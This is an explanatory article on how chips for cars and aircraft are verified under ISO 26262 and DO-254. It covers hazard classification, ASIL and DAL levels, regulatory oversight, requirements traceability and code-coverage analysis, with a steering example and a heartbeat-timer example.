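# Verification requirements for safety-critical chips under ISO 26262 and DO-254

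## Safety-critical chips and the two standards

ISO 26262 and DO-254 are engineering standards for electronics whose failure could injure people. ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, and DO-254 covers the electronic hardware of aircraft. Each sets out what a developer must do and what evidence it must keep before a chip goes into a car or aeroplane.

Electric power steering is a typical function of this kind. A sensor measures how hard the driver turns the steering wheel, an electronic control unit calculates how much help to give, and a motor adds its torque to the driver's. The steering column still joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, so the driver can steer if the motor fails, though with more effort. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, analyses a generic system of this kind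 for the US Department of Transportation. The hazards it identifies include sideways movement that the driver did not steer and sudden loss of assistance without warning. One malfunction that could cause the sideways movement is a torque reading in the wrong direction, where the driver pulls left but the electronics register a pull to the right.

A chip can produce that wrong reading in two ways. The first is a systematic fault, which is a mistake in the requirements, the design or the software tools that turned the design into a chip. For example, the designer may have mishandled negative numbers, so that the reading changes sign under one rare combination of conditions. Every car with that chip then has the fault from the day it leaves the factory, and the wrong reading appears whenever those conditions recur.

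A single chip can also go wrong even when its design is right, which is called a random hardware fault. Chips usually store signed numbers in a code whose first bit marks the sign. In eight bits, 00000101 stands for +5. If a stray particle flips the first bit, the value becomes 10000101, which stands for −123, turning a command for a gentle pull one way into a hard pull the other way. Random hardware faults can be transient, like this flipped bit, which the next reading overwrites, or permanent, like a broken transistor.

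Random faults and design errors need different remedies. A second, identical chip that checks the first one's answers will catch most random faults, since two chips rarely break in the same way at the same moment. It will not catch a design error, because both chips compute the same wrong answer. Design review, in turn, cannot stop a transistor from wearing out. The developer must therefore show separately that the design is correct and that a correct design stays safe when the hardware breaks.

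### From requirements to silicon

Most of the work under DO-254 concerns custom devices, which are chips whose logic the developer designs. Some are ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), whose circuits are permanently fixed when they are manufactured. Others are FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) or similar programmable logic devices, which the developer buys blank and then configures. All of them go through much the same development process, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in its circular on DO-254, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022).

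The design process starts with requirements. For example, the steering chip might have to switch the motor off if two torque sensors disagree by more than a set amount for five milliseconds. The designers use the requirements to draw up a conceptual design, which settles the main blocks and how they connect. They then write the detailed design, mostly in a hardware description language (HDL). HDL code looks like software, but it describes circuits that all operate at once rather than instructions that a processor follows in turn. The designers also set constraints, such as how quickly signals must settle and which pin carries which signal.

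Tools automate most of the remaining steps. A synthesis tool converts the HDL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and storage cells with the connections between them. A place-and-route tool then produces the layout by positioning each gate and drawing the wiring. Engineers now know the length of every wire and can check whether each signal will arrive before the next clock tick, even if the chip is hot, its supply voltage is low, or manufacturing variation has made it slow. The developer then sends the layout to the factory for an ASIC, or loads the finished configuration into the blank part for an FPGA.

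Each conversion can introduce a systematic fault. A designer can misread a requirement, a synthesis tool can translate code incorrectly, or a signal can arrive late. Verification, which means checking that the finished device meets its requirements, takes up most of the effort.

Validation checks whether the requirements themselves are correct and complete. A chip that meets the five-millisecond rule above by cutting the motor on time passes verification. But Becker and colleagues list a sudden, unannounced loss of assistance as a hazard, so the rule is incomplete, and testing the chip against it won't reveal that. DO-254 addresses validation only for "derived" requirements, which the hardware designers add themselves. The FAA thought this too narrow and extended validation to every requirement on a custom device, because designers often reword or split the higher-level requirements they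 receive.

Engineers can test a finished chip in every possible situation only if it is very small. A circuit that only adds two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and testing a billion pairs a second would take more than 580 years. A control chip also has memory, so its response depends on what happened earlier. With only 1,000 storage cells, it has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible internal states, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. Most of those never occur in use, but the developer does not know in advance which ones will. Engineers can prove some properties mathematically for all states at once, but seldom the entire behaviour of a large chip.

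The FAA's rules reflect this limit. A custom device is simple only if a comprehensive set of tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions. The criteria include the number of functions, interfaces, independent clocks and control-logic states. All other devices are complex, and a device made entirely of simple parts may still be complex. For a simple device, the developer defines the functions, verifies them completely, keeps the design under version control and checks that the built device conforms to it. For a complex device, the developer must follow DO-254 in full, which requires evidence of how the chip was designed as well as test results.

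### Where the standards came from

DO-254 is the older of the two standards. Sénéchal and Crestey (2010), in *DO254 User group, an industry initiative*, traced it to the growing use of complex electronic hardware in most safety-critical aircraft functions. Two industry standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote it together and published it in April 2000. The European edition, ED-80, is technically equivalent. DO-254 covers only hardware; a sister document, DO-178C, covers aircraft software.

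DO-254 had no official standing until June 2005, when the FAA recognised it in a short circular, AC 20-152, which applied it to complex custom devices. The October 2022 replacement, AC 20-152A, is far more detailed and adds numbered objectives for custom devices (including simple ones), ready-made design blocks and chips, and circuit boards. It applies to hardware at the three strictest of aviation's five Development Assurance Levels (DALs), which are based on how bad a failure would be. AC 20-152A excludes particle strikes and similar events, so its objectives mainly address systematic faults.

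ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, to road vehicles. The first edition, published in 2011, gave little guidance specific to chips. The second, published in December 2018, added *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (ISO, 2018), a volume of well over 150 pages on semiconductors. It covers both systematic and random faults, and explains how to avoid errors in a digital design, estimate a chip's failure rate, and inject faults to test whether the chip's protection works.

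ISO 26262 covers a vehicle's electronics and software from first concept to decommissioning, but only for hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. The scope statement of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* excludes "nominal performance". For example, if an emergency braking system works as designed, but the design makes it brake too gently to avoid a collision, ISO 26262 does not cover that failing.

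Both standards are under revision, and neither revision is close to done. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DO-254*, Gilbert Amato, then EUROCAE's secretary general, thought a decision to update DO-254 could come at the beginning of 2010, but formal work started only in 2024. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 243* (2024) attributes the revision to a list of clarifications that regulators and companies had accumulated over years of use, and to the need for guidance, missing from the 2000 text, on newer techniques such as model-based development. The joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee first had to report on what to change, and the revision itself began with a meeting in California in February 2025. StClair (2025), in *RTCA Blog*, a column published by the verification-tool company LDRA, described a plan to finish in two to three years, incorporate the objectives of AC 20-152A,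 leave the structure largely alone and put off cybersecurity to a later revision. The target date in EUROCAE's *Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* is now 31 March 2028, slightly later than that plan allowed. In its June status report, the FAA (2026) listed DO-254A as still in work, with a new circular, AC 20-152B, to accompany it.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is also at an early stage. The comment period on a working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* closed on 3 March 2026. The revision of the semiconductor volume, which the German standards body DIN lists under ISO's *Road vehicles*, began in October 2024 and is also a working draft. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety certification company UL forecast a release in 2027. That now looks optimistic, since national standards bodies still have to vote on later drafts. For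 now, developers work to the 2018 edition for cars and to DO-254, published in 2000, together with the 2022 circular for aircraft.

### What legal force they have

Neither standard is law, but in aviation, airworthiness regulations require anyone seeking approval for an aircraft or a piece of its equipment to show the authority that the electronics comply. The FAA describes its circular, and with it DO-254, as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of doing so, and adds that the circular does not have the force of law. A company that chooses this route should follow it in all applicable respects unless the FAA accepts a deviation. *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), allows another method if it ensures an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it for the product in question. In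 practice, most companies would rather follow DO-254 than have to persuade a regulator that their own method is as good.

In most countries, no such authority enforces ISO 26262. Becker and colleagues, for example, followed its method in a study for the US government, but stressed that their results were illustrative and not a minimum set of safety requirements. The standard binds companies mainly through contracts. A carmaker includes it in the contract with a steering supplier, which passes the terms on to the chip maker. ISO 26262 itself sets requirements for these customer-supplier relationships.

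In *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考*, an article in the trade newspaper China Automotive News, the Chinese chip company Novosense outlines how safety duties are divided (董, 2026). The chip maker shows that the chip meets its safety requirements under stated assumptions, the system supplier shows that those assumptions hold in the actual system, and the carmaker shows that the whole vehicle meets its safety goals. This broad division is clear, but disputes arise over the assumptions. For instance, the chip maker may assume in the safety manual that a separate watchdog chip monitors the chip. If the system supplier relies on the chip's internal watchdog instead, the chip maker's safety figures no longer hold, so the contract should state who is responsible for catching such a mismatch.

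Liability also presses companies, less directly, to follow ISO 26262. After a crash, a claimant's lawyers can cite the standard as a record of what careful manufacturers do, and a company that ignored it will have to explain why. Compliance does not guarantee a successful defence.

Some countries go further and make the standard part of type approval, the official clearance a vehicle model needs before sale. China has done this for steering. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Steering system of motor vehicles* (2025), a mandatory standard in force since 1 July 2026, has a binding annex on functional safety that covers documents, verification and validation. It cites all parts of GB/T 34590, the Chinese version of ISO 26262. According to MeroAuto's *China greenlights full steer-by-wire systems under new 2026 standard*, the new rules also allow steering with no mechanical link.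 Without that link, the driver has no mechanical backup if the electronics fail.

Three more mandatory Chinese standards, on emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving, take the same approach. None has a clause on chips, but as 董 reported, they require a review of functional-safety documents for approval, alongside track and road tests, and the method in GB/T 34590 extends the vehicle's safety goals to each safety-related chip. Previously, such documents were only recommended and customary in the industry. Xi Wenxia, a chip-safety specialist at a Shenzhen automotive chip firm, told the newspaper that driving tests alone are not enough because they cannot reproduce the full range of faults inside a chip, and so cannot show that the car stays safe when one occurs.

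## Setting the required rigour and getting it reviewed

Under both standards, the developer first works out how much harm a chip's failure could do, which determines how much evidence is required. The same HDL mistake could dim a car's reading lamp or turn its wheels, and only the second is likely to be fatal. ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D, where D is the strictest, and DO-254 uses Development Assurance Levels (DALs) from E to A, where A is the strictest.

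### Rating a hazard in a car

Under ISO 26262, the analysis begins with the whole vehicle. The carmaker lists the ways a system could misbehave, considers each one in a range of driving situations, and rates every combination for severity, exposure and controllability. Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System*, did this for a system that could also turn the rear wheels. They used 26 driving situations, built from seven variables such as speed, road type and visibility.

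Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, where survival is uncertain or people die. ISO 26262 suggests judging it with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades single injuries up to 6. On that scale, S3 means a more than 10% chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury. Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in the situation, and E4 covers anything above about 10% of driving time. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how hard it is for the driver or others nearby to avoid the harm. The analyst assumes that the fault happens, so none of the three ratings measures how likely it is. The resulting ASIL sets how hard the developer must work to prevent the fault.

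If a car swerves without being steered, at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, it may hit another vehicle or a barrier, so the severity is S3. Exposure is E4 because drivers spend more than a tenth of their time in such conditions, and controllability is C3 because hardly anyone could correct the swerve in time. Together, these ratings give ASIL D. The Japanese steering maker JTEKT gives electric power steering the same three ratings.

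ISO 26262 gives the level in a lookup table, but for ratings of 1 and above, adding the three digits gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower falls under "quality management", meaning the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Each step down in one factor therefore lowers the level by one. Becker and colleagues rated steering that responds too weakly at 40 to 100 km/h on a country road as ASIL C. They kept S3 and E4 but chose C2, because the car is slower and the driver still has some steering.

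Each hazard takes the highest ASIL of any situation in which it can occur. In the steering study, unintended sideways movement received ASIL D, too little steering C, sudden loss of assistance B and dragging rear wheels A. The B rating depends on the driver still being able to turn the wheels by hand. This is impossible in a steer-by-wire car with no steering column, so the controllability rating has to change.

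These ratings depend on judgement, and exposure ratings can also be manipulated. Becker and colleagues note that if they had treated the curvature of the road as a separate factor, the exposure rating for unintended movement would probably have fallen. An analyst who divides driving into enough narrow situations could lower the exposure rating from E4 to E2, and the ASIL from D to B, without changing the car. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) gives companies a common method and example results to compare with their own, but it covers only collision hazards from motion-control systems in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes.

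The carmaker then writes a safety goal for each hazard, such as preventing the steering from turning by itself. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, the goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, and so does every requirement that engineers derive from the goal. The steering study had four goals and 125 such requirements. A chip maker that sells to many customers has no particular vehicle to analyse, so it assumes an ASIL and designs to that.

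The level then determines the methods. ISO 26262 lists methods in tables and marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each ASIL. In the software volume, for instance, graceful degradation (keeping a reduced service running) is the only error-handling mechanism highly recommended at ASIL C. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

### From failure condition to DAL

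Aircraft engineers start from the "failure condition", the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. For large aeroplanes, each class of failure condition has a probability target and a matching DAL.

| Failure condition | Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
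| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit among them.

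No one can confirm such a figure by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate it from component failure rates, which works for parts that wear out or break at random but not for design errors. Schwierz and Forsberg (2018), in *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics*, point out that no accepted method can measure how many errors remain in a design after a given process. In a phrase the two borrow, developers can only "show how hard we have tried", and the DAL sets how hard they must try. ISO 26262 makes the same split, with numerical targets for random faults, in failures per billion hours, and ASIL-graded methods for design errors.

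Aviation has no separate score for controllability, but assumptions about how the crew will respond still affect the classification. These assumptions can be wrong. In 2019 the FAA reclassified a flight-computer fault on the Boeing 737 MAX as catastrophic after simulator tests of how pilots handled it.

DO-254 gives much the same guidance for levels A and B, and the amount of work required drops more below level B. At levels A and B, someone independent must validate the requirements of a custom device, and the developer must document how the device should behave under abnormal conditions. At level C, the lowest level the FAA's circular covers, only a limited set of the FAA's objectives applies.

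### Splitting a requirement between two parts

ASIL D work is expensive, and ISO 26262 lets developers reduce it through ASIL decomposition. If two parts of a design can each prevent the hazard alone, the developer may develop them to lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one under ordinary quality management. With A counted as 1 and D as 4, the two levels always add up to the original. Engineers record the original level in brackets after the new one, as in "B(D)", so that it isn't forgotten.

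Becker and colleagues list decomposition among the techniques manufacturers use to reach an ASIL, alongside redundancy and plausibility checks. In a steering system, one processor might calculate the motor's torque while a second calculates the permitted range and cuts the motor if the torque falls outside it. Unintended steering then occurs only if both processors fail at the same time.

That argument holds only if the two halves fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are unrelated, both halves fail together once in 100 million demands. But if 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both halves, the pair fails about once in a million demands, a hundred times as often as the developer calculated.

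Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. If both processors read the same torque sensor and it reports a pull to the left as a pull to the right, both will compute the same wrong result. They may also share a power supply, a clock or a code library, or one may overwrite the other's memory. On a single chip, they also share the same silicon and its temperature. Two identical processors have the same design errors, so duplication alone cannot justify a lower ASIL.

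Using separate design teams prevents shared errors less than one might expect, because both teams can misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

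ISO 26262 therefore requires an analysis of these dependent failures. If the developer cannot show enough independence, both halves go back to the original ASIL. Decomposition does not relax the targets for random faults, and the developer must still integrate and test the two halves together at the original ASIL. Aviation's system-level guidance, ARP4754, similarly allows two independent items at DAL B to replace one item at DAL A in supporting a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

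### Simple or complex

Whether a custom device counts as simple, and so fully verifiable, depends on its design, regardless of how bad its failure would be. The FAA's criteria include the number of functions, interfaces and clocks, how simple the signal processing is, whether the whole circuit runs in step with a clock, and whether its blocks and state machines are independent. A state machine is control logic that moves between a fixed set of states, such as "off", "starting" and "running".

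Independence between state machines matters because interactions multiply the testing. Ten independent state machines with ten states each have 100 states to check in total. If each can affect the others, there are ten billion combinations to check.

The FAA sets no numerical limits for classifying a device as simple or complex, and applicants may propose their own criteria. An applicant who classifies a device as simple must therefore justify that in writing, but classifying it as complex needs no justification.

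An applicant has good reason to classify a device as simple, because the FAA then accepts far fewer records of the design process, and the developer can include them in the documents for other hardware. In the 2008 version of its internal instructions, the FAA suggested just four documents: a plan, a verification plan, a list identifying the exact configuration, and a closing summary. The developer must still review the test cases, check the chip's timing across variations in temperature, voltage and manufacture, and assess the design tools. But if the FAA rejects the classification late in the project, the company may have to reconstruct months of design records that it never kept.

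### The plan

Companies avoid that kind of surprise by agreeing the approach with the authority at the start. The applicant sets it out in a Plan for Hardware Aspects of Certification (PHAC). The plan states the DAL of each custom device, whether it is simple or complex, and what the applicant will do to meet each of the FAA's objectives. It can also cover topics outside those objectives, such as protection against particle strikes. At the end, the applicant submits a summary of what it did, including any departures from the plan.

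The ISO 26262 counterpart is the safety plan, which assigns responsibilities and schedules the safety work and its reviews. The standard's management volume requires the company to first analyse whether the product is new, modified, or an existing design used in a new environment, since a part that was safe in one car may not be safe in another. The company may drop or adapt some activities, but it has to give reasons. When a carmaker and its supplier share the work, a development interface agreement records who does what. The company puts the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe, and can release it in stages during development.

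No public authority has to approve a safety plan. A carmaker can insist on seeing its supplier's plan, but otherwise the plan stays inside the company, and its quality depends on the company's own reviewers.

### The reviews

For years the FAA compared the work with the PHAC in four reviews, known as stages of involvement. The first covered the plans before much design work had begun, so problems in them came up while they were still easy to fix. The second covered the requirements and design, the third the verification, and the fourth the finished evidence just before approval.

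In 2017 the FAA removed the four stages from its instructions on hardware. *The Implications of Order 8110.105A*, by the certification consultancy Patmos Engineering, attributes the change to industry pressure for more flexible oversight. Many companies still organise their projects around the four stages. The FAA's current instructions to its staff, *Airborne Electronic Hardware Approval Guidelines* (2024), do not fix the number of reviews and allow for none.

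The instructions include optional worksheets for deciding how closely to supervise a project. The reviewer awards up to 207 points for the applicant's experience and record, the simplicity of the design and the quality of the FAA's delegates on the project. More points mean less supervision. At DAL A, a project gets medium involvement if it scores above 130 and high involvement if it scores below that. At DAL C, the involvement is medium or low.

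High complexity and new technology can lower a project's score by at most 30 points. A company with full marks on everything else would score 177 for a complex, entirely novel DAL A device and qualify for medium involvement. A good reputation can therefore outweigh a great deal of novelty on the worksheet, although the FAA tells its staff to use judgement.

ISO 26262 defines three kinds of review, which it calls confirmation measures. A confirmation review checks a key document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, against the standard. A functional safety audit examines whether the company followed its planned processes. A functional safety assessment uses the results of the other two to judge whether the product is safe. *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, from the Chinese automotive engineering site 42how, stresses that a project can pass the reviews and the audit with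 safety measures that follow the rules but don't work well enough.

The standard also grades how far the reviewer must stand from the work:

- **I0:** the company should carry out the measure, and if it does, someone other than the author must do it.
- **I1:** someone other than the author must do it.
- **I2:** the reviewer must come from another team, with a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the reviewer must come from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product.

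The grade generally rises with the ASIL, and at ASIL D both the audit and the assessment require I3. The hazard analysis needs an I3 review whatever the ASIL, because it determines the ASIL, and an error in the analysis could otherwise lower the standard of its own review.

Even I3 allows a reviewer from another department of the same company, provided that the project's managers have no authority over that department.

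Schwierz and Forsberg compared the first edition of ISO 26262 with DO-254, process by process. They judged the two equal on planning and on checking that a company follows its own processes. They rated ISO 26262 lower on verification, partly because it required independence only for confirmation measures, while DO-254 also requires it for the verification work itself. They compared the wording of the standards, and companies may do more or less in practice than either standard requires.

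### Who does the checking

In aviation, the authority makes the final decision but does only part of the checking. The FAA can delegate both desk reviews and site visits to "designees". Some are individual engineers, either consultants or employees of the applicant. Others are paid by a large manufacturer and work in a unit there that the FAA has authorised to act on its behalf. Europe has a related arrangement, in which EASA approves a company's design organisation and then accepts much of its work without checking it again.

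Critics argue that people cannot freely review the work of an employer who controls their pay and promotion. They gained evidence after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when a congressional investigation published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In that survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that prohibits interference with such employees and requires the FAA to approve their appointment at large manufacturers.

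The FAA defends delegation by saying it could not do the work alone. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A government reviewer who visits for a few days also may not know a chip's weak points as well as an engineer who has worked on it for two years.

This is a strong case for using the manufacturer's engineers, but it doesn't address the complaint about pressure. More independence for designees would address it, but the FAA's worksheet gives independence little weight. A project earns 10 of the 207 points if its designee has full autonomy and none if the designee has little, a difference that will seldom change the level of supervision.

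In the car industry, the customer does much of the checking because a supplier that falls short of ISO 26262 is usually in breach of contract, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association. Carmakers send their own auditors or ask for a report from an assessor such as the German testing company TÜV SÜD. The chip maker usually hires and pays the assessor, so the assessor has a commercial reason to keep the client, but it also has a reputation to protect. ISO 26262 does not define the relationship between the assessor and the chip maker. Schwierz and Forsberg asked how far an aviation authority could rely on an assessor's certificate, but left open what methods the assessors used and which areas they examined.

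The law adds the least to the requirements of ISO 26262 in the United States. Carmakers there certify that each vehicle meets the safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which does not approve vehicles before sale. The agency buys and tests some models, investigates defects and can order recalls. Its standards do not require ISO 26262, so a carmaker can sell a car without any official having seen the safety case for its steering chip.

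The European Union and many other countries use type approval, in which a government authority approves each vehicle model based on tests and documents, usually after a designated technical service has examined them. The United Nations regulation on steering, which these countries widely apply, has an annex on complex electronic controls that requires the manufacturer to explain its safety concept and show how the system behaves when parts of it fail. The technical service checks this by testing. Many manufacturers use their ISO 26262 work as the evidence. However, the technical service examines the steering system as a whole and seldom looks at the design records of a single chip, which an aviation authority can demand to see.

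## Writing requirements, tracing them and verifying the design

A chip's design records consist mainly of requirements and links that show where each requirement came from, which part of the design meets it and which test confirmed that. Engineers call this traceability.

Suppose a processor on an aircraft controls an actuator, a motor that moves part of the wing. A custom chip between them can cut the actuator's power. While the processor is running properly, it sends the chip a short pulse, called a heartbeat, every 0.4 milliseconds (ms). The system requirement is "Disable the actuator output within 2 ms of losing the heartbeat signal."

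### From system requirement to test result

The chip cannot use the whole 2 ms, because the power electronics behind it need up to 0.9 ms to remove the current. The hardware engineers therefore allow the chip 1 ms to detect the loss, which tolerates one missing pulse, and another 0.01 ms to switch its output off.

The engineers also have to decide what happens if the heartbeat comes back. A processor that has stopped and restarted may no longer have the actuator's position, so they specify that the output stays off until the processor sends a reset command. This behavior isn't in the system requirement, so it is a derived requirement. The engineers must report it to the people who assess the whole system's safety, because an actuator that stays off can also be a hazard.

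A designer then writes the HDL code. A timer counts the ticks of a 10 MHz clock and goes back to zero at every pulse. If it reaches 10,000 ticks, or 1 ms, the heartbeat is lost. Meanwhile a second engineer writes the tests from the requirements alone. A trace table for the unfinished project might look like this:

| System requirement | Chip requirement | HDL block | Test case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
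| S-12: actuator off within 2 ms of heartbeat loss | C-41: detect the loss after 1 ms without a pulse | Timer | T-41: stop the pulses and time the detection | Pass |
| S-12 | C-42: switch the output off within 0.01 ms of detection | Output gate | T-42: time the output after detection | Pass |
| None (derived) | C-43: keep the output off until a reset command | Latch | None | None |
| None | None | Override | None | None |

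Reading from left to right, an engineer finds that C-43 has no test, so nobody has checked whether the latch works. Reading from right to left, the engineer finds an override block that traces to no requirement. Perhaps the designer added it to keep the actuator running during laboratory work. If a stray signal switched it on in flight, it would keep the actuator powered after the processor had failed, and requirements-based testing would not cover that case. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that aircraft software follows the same two-way rule under DO-178C, with the developer implementing and testing every requirement and every function having a requirement to justify it.

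A table can be complete even when the design is wrong. Suppose the designer gave the timer 13 bits instead of 14. A 13-bit counter rolls over to zero after 8,191, so it would never reach 10,000 and the chip would never detect a lost heartbeat. The links in the first row would be the same, and only the test result would change.

### The FAA's objectives, level by level

The FAA's circular AC 20-152A has seven objectives for this work, numbered CD-3 to CD-9 (CD stands for custom device).

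| Objective | DAL A and B | DAL C |
|---|---|---|
| CD-3: validate all chip requirements | Yes, independently | Yes |
| CD-4: review the detailed design | Against the requirements, conceptual design and design standards | Against the design standards only |
| CD-5: review the design tools' reports | Yes | Yes |
| CD-6: review the test cases | Yes | Yes |
| CD-7: verify timing under all operating conditions | Yes | Yes |
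| CD-8: define abnormal conditions as requirements | Yes | No |
| CD-9: set criteria for code coverage | Yes, if the developer uses it for elemental analysis | No |

According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), developers at DAL D do not have to trace low-level requirements or measure how much of the HDL code their tests exercise.

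**CD-3.** The heartbeat requirement has an ambiguity that validation should catch. "Losing the signal" could mean the moment of the last pulse or the moment 0.4 ms later when the next one failed to arrive. An engineer who assumed the later moment could allow 1.4 ms for detection, and the actuator would then switch off 2.31 ms after the last pulse. A reviewer who spots the ambiguity has to ask the system engineers which moment they meant.

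Under **CD-4**, the reviewer at DAL A and B compares the HDL code with the requirements and the conceptual design, and has a good chance of noticing the override block. The reviewer also checks the code against the company's design standards, such as a rule that every state machine must have a defined state after a reset. At DAL C, the objective covers only those standards, so code that follows them can pass even if it implements no requirement.

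**CD-5.** DO-254 does not explicitly require anyone to read the reports of the synthesis and place-and-route tools, so the FAA added that requirement. Suppose the designer duplicates the timer in case one copy breaks. A synthesis tool may treat the second copy as redundant and remove it to save space. The removal appears in the tool's report, but simulations of the original HDL code still show two timers.

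**CD-6.** A reviewer must confirm that each test suits its requirement and that the tests together cover the requirement fully. A test that stops the pulses and checks the output 5 ms later would pass a chip that takes 4 ms to react. The tests also need to check that the output stays on while pulses keep arriving; otherwise, a chip whose output never switches on could pass.

**CD-7.** Engineers usually check timing across variations in temperature, voltage and manufacture with static timing analysis, in which a tool adds up the delays along every path in the circuit without simulating its operation. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) warns of two problems. The tools use the temperature of the silicon, but the equipment's specification usually gives the temperature outside the package, so engineers have to convert carefully. The analysis also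 does not cover delays longer than one clock period. The heartbeat timer runs for 10,000 periods, so the analysis can show that each tick works but not that the chip detects the loss after 1 ms.

The developer needs a test for that. The FAA recommends testing the physical chip, but some conditions are hard to create on a bench and some signals never reach a pin. In those cases the developer can simulate the post-layout netlist, a model of the finished circuit with its real delays, but must justify doing so.

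**CD-8.** Abnormal conditions need their own requirements, because requirements-based tests cover only what the requirements specify. For example, a processor stuck in a loop might send pulses ten times too fast, and a timer that restarts at each pulse would not detect the fault.

*Advanced Verification Methods for Safety-Critical Airborne Electronic Hardware* (Butka, 2015), a study for the FAA, gives an example from serial data links, where a "stop bit" marks the end of each message. If the stop bit is missing, a chip that follows the protocol exactly can wait for it forever and lock up the whole system. Butka also recalls a chip that worked after one reset but malfunctioned if a second followed immediately. Neither the designers nor the verification team had thought of that case. Constrained random testing, in which a tool generates any input that the requirements don't forbid, revealed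 the problem.

Random tests have diminishing returns because they increasingly repeat conditions that earlier tests have covered. If 1,000 conditions are equally likely, reaching them all takes more than 7,000 random tests on average.

### Elemental analysis: a worked gap

Tests written from the requirements can miss parts of the design, because the test writer deliberately ignores how the design was built. DO-254 calls for an additional check at DAL A and B, but not at DAL C. Most developers choose elemental analysis, which checks whether those tests have exercised every element of the design.

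An "element" was originally a gate or similar part on a circuit diagram, according to Tech Design Forums' *Using assertions in 'elemental analysis' for airborne hardware development* (2012), a paper from Boeing and the tool company Mentor Graphics. When designers moved to HDL, the element became a piece of code, and simulators could automatically record which pieces had run, a measure called code coverage.

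Under CD-9 the applicant chooses the coverage criteria. The FAA's best practices suggest four: the tests execute every statement, take every branch in each direction, exercise every condition in a decision, and visit every state and transition of each state machine. The first is the weakest. If an output depends on two inputs both being 1, two tests can execute every statement and still leave two of the four input combinations untried.

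Here is the logic of the heartbeat timer in simplified code:

```
if pulse = 1 then
    count := 0
elsif count = limit then
    lost := 1
elsif count > limit then
    lost := 1
else
    count := count + 1
end if
```

The limit is 10,000. All the tests pass, but the coverage report shows that none of them reached the branch for a count above the limit. That is unsurprising, since the counter stops when it reaches 10,000. There are four possible reasons why the branch exists:

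- **A missing test.** A requirement may let the processor lower the limit to 6,000 during landing. If a pulse is late and the count is already at 7,000 when the limit changes, the chip takes this branch. The developer needs to add a test that changes the limit at that moment.
- **A missing requirement.** The processor may need to lower the limit, but nobody wrote that down. The developer must write the requirement, validate it and then test it.
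- **Dead code.** The limit may have been adjustable in an older product from which the designer copied the timer. Here it is fixed, so the branch has no purpose and the designer should remove it.
- **Deliberate protection.** A particle strike could flip the counter's top bit and turn 5,000 into 13,192. Without the branch, the 14-bit counter would run on to 16,383, roll over to zero and count to 10,000 again. The chip would detect the loss after 1.82 ms, and the actuator would switch off after about 2.7 ms. The branch should stay, and the developer must explain why ordinary tests cannot reach it or force the fault in a simulation.

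All four produce the same line in the coverage report, so an engineer has to investigate. Elemental analysis discourages tests that have no basis in a requirement, according to Tech Design Forums. A test written only to force the counter above the limit would be quicker than investigating, but it would raise the coverage to 100% and hide the missing requirement or the dead code.

### What full coverage leaves out

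Code coverage only measures code that exists. If the designer had forgotten the latch that keeps the output off, the coverage report would show no gap, because there would be no latch code to leave untested. The FAA's circular warns that coverage does not assess whether the requirements-based testing is complete. Coverage is even less able to show whether the requirements themselves are complete, which is the purpose of validation under CD-3.

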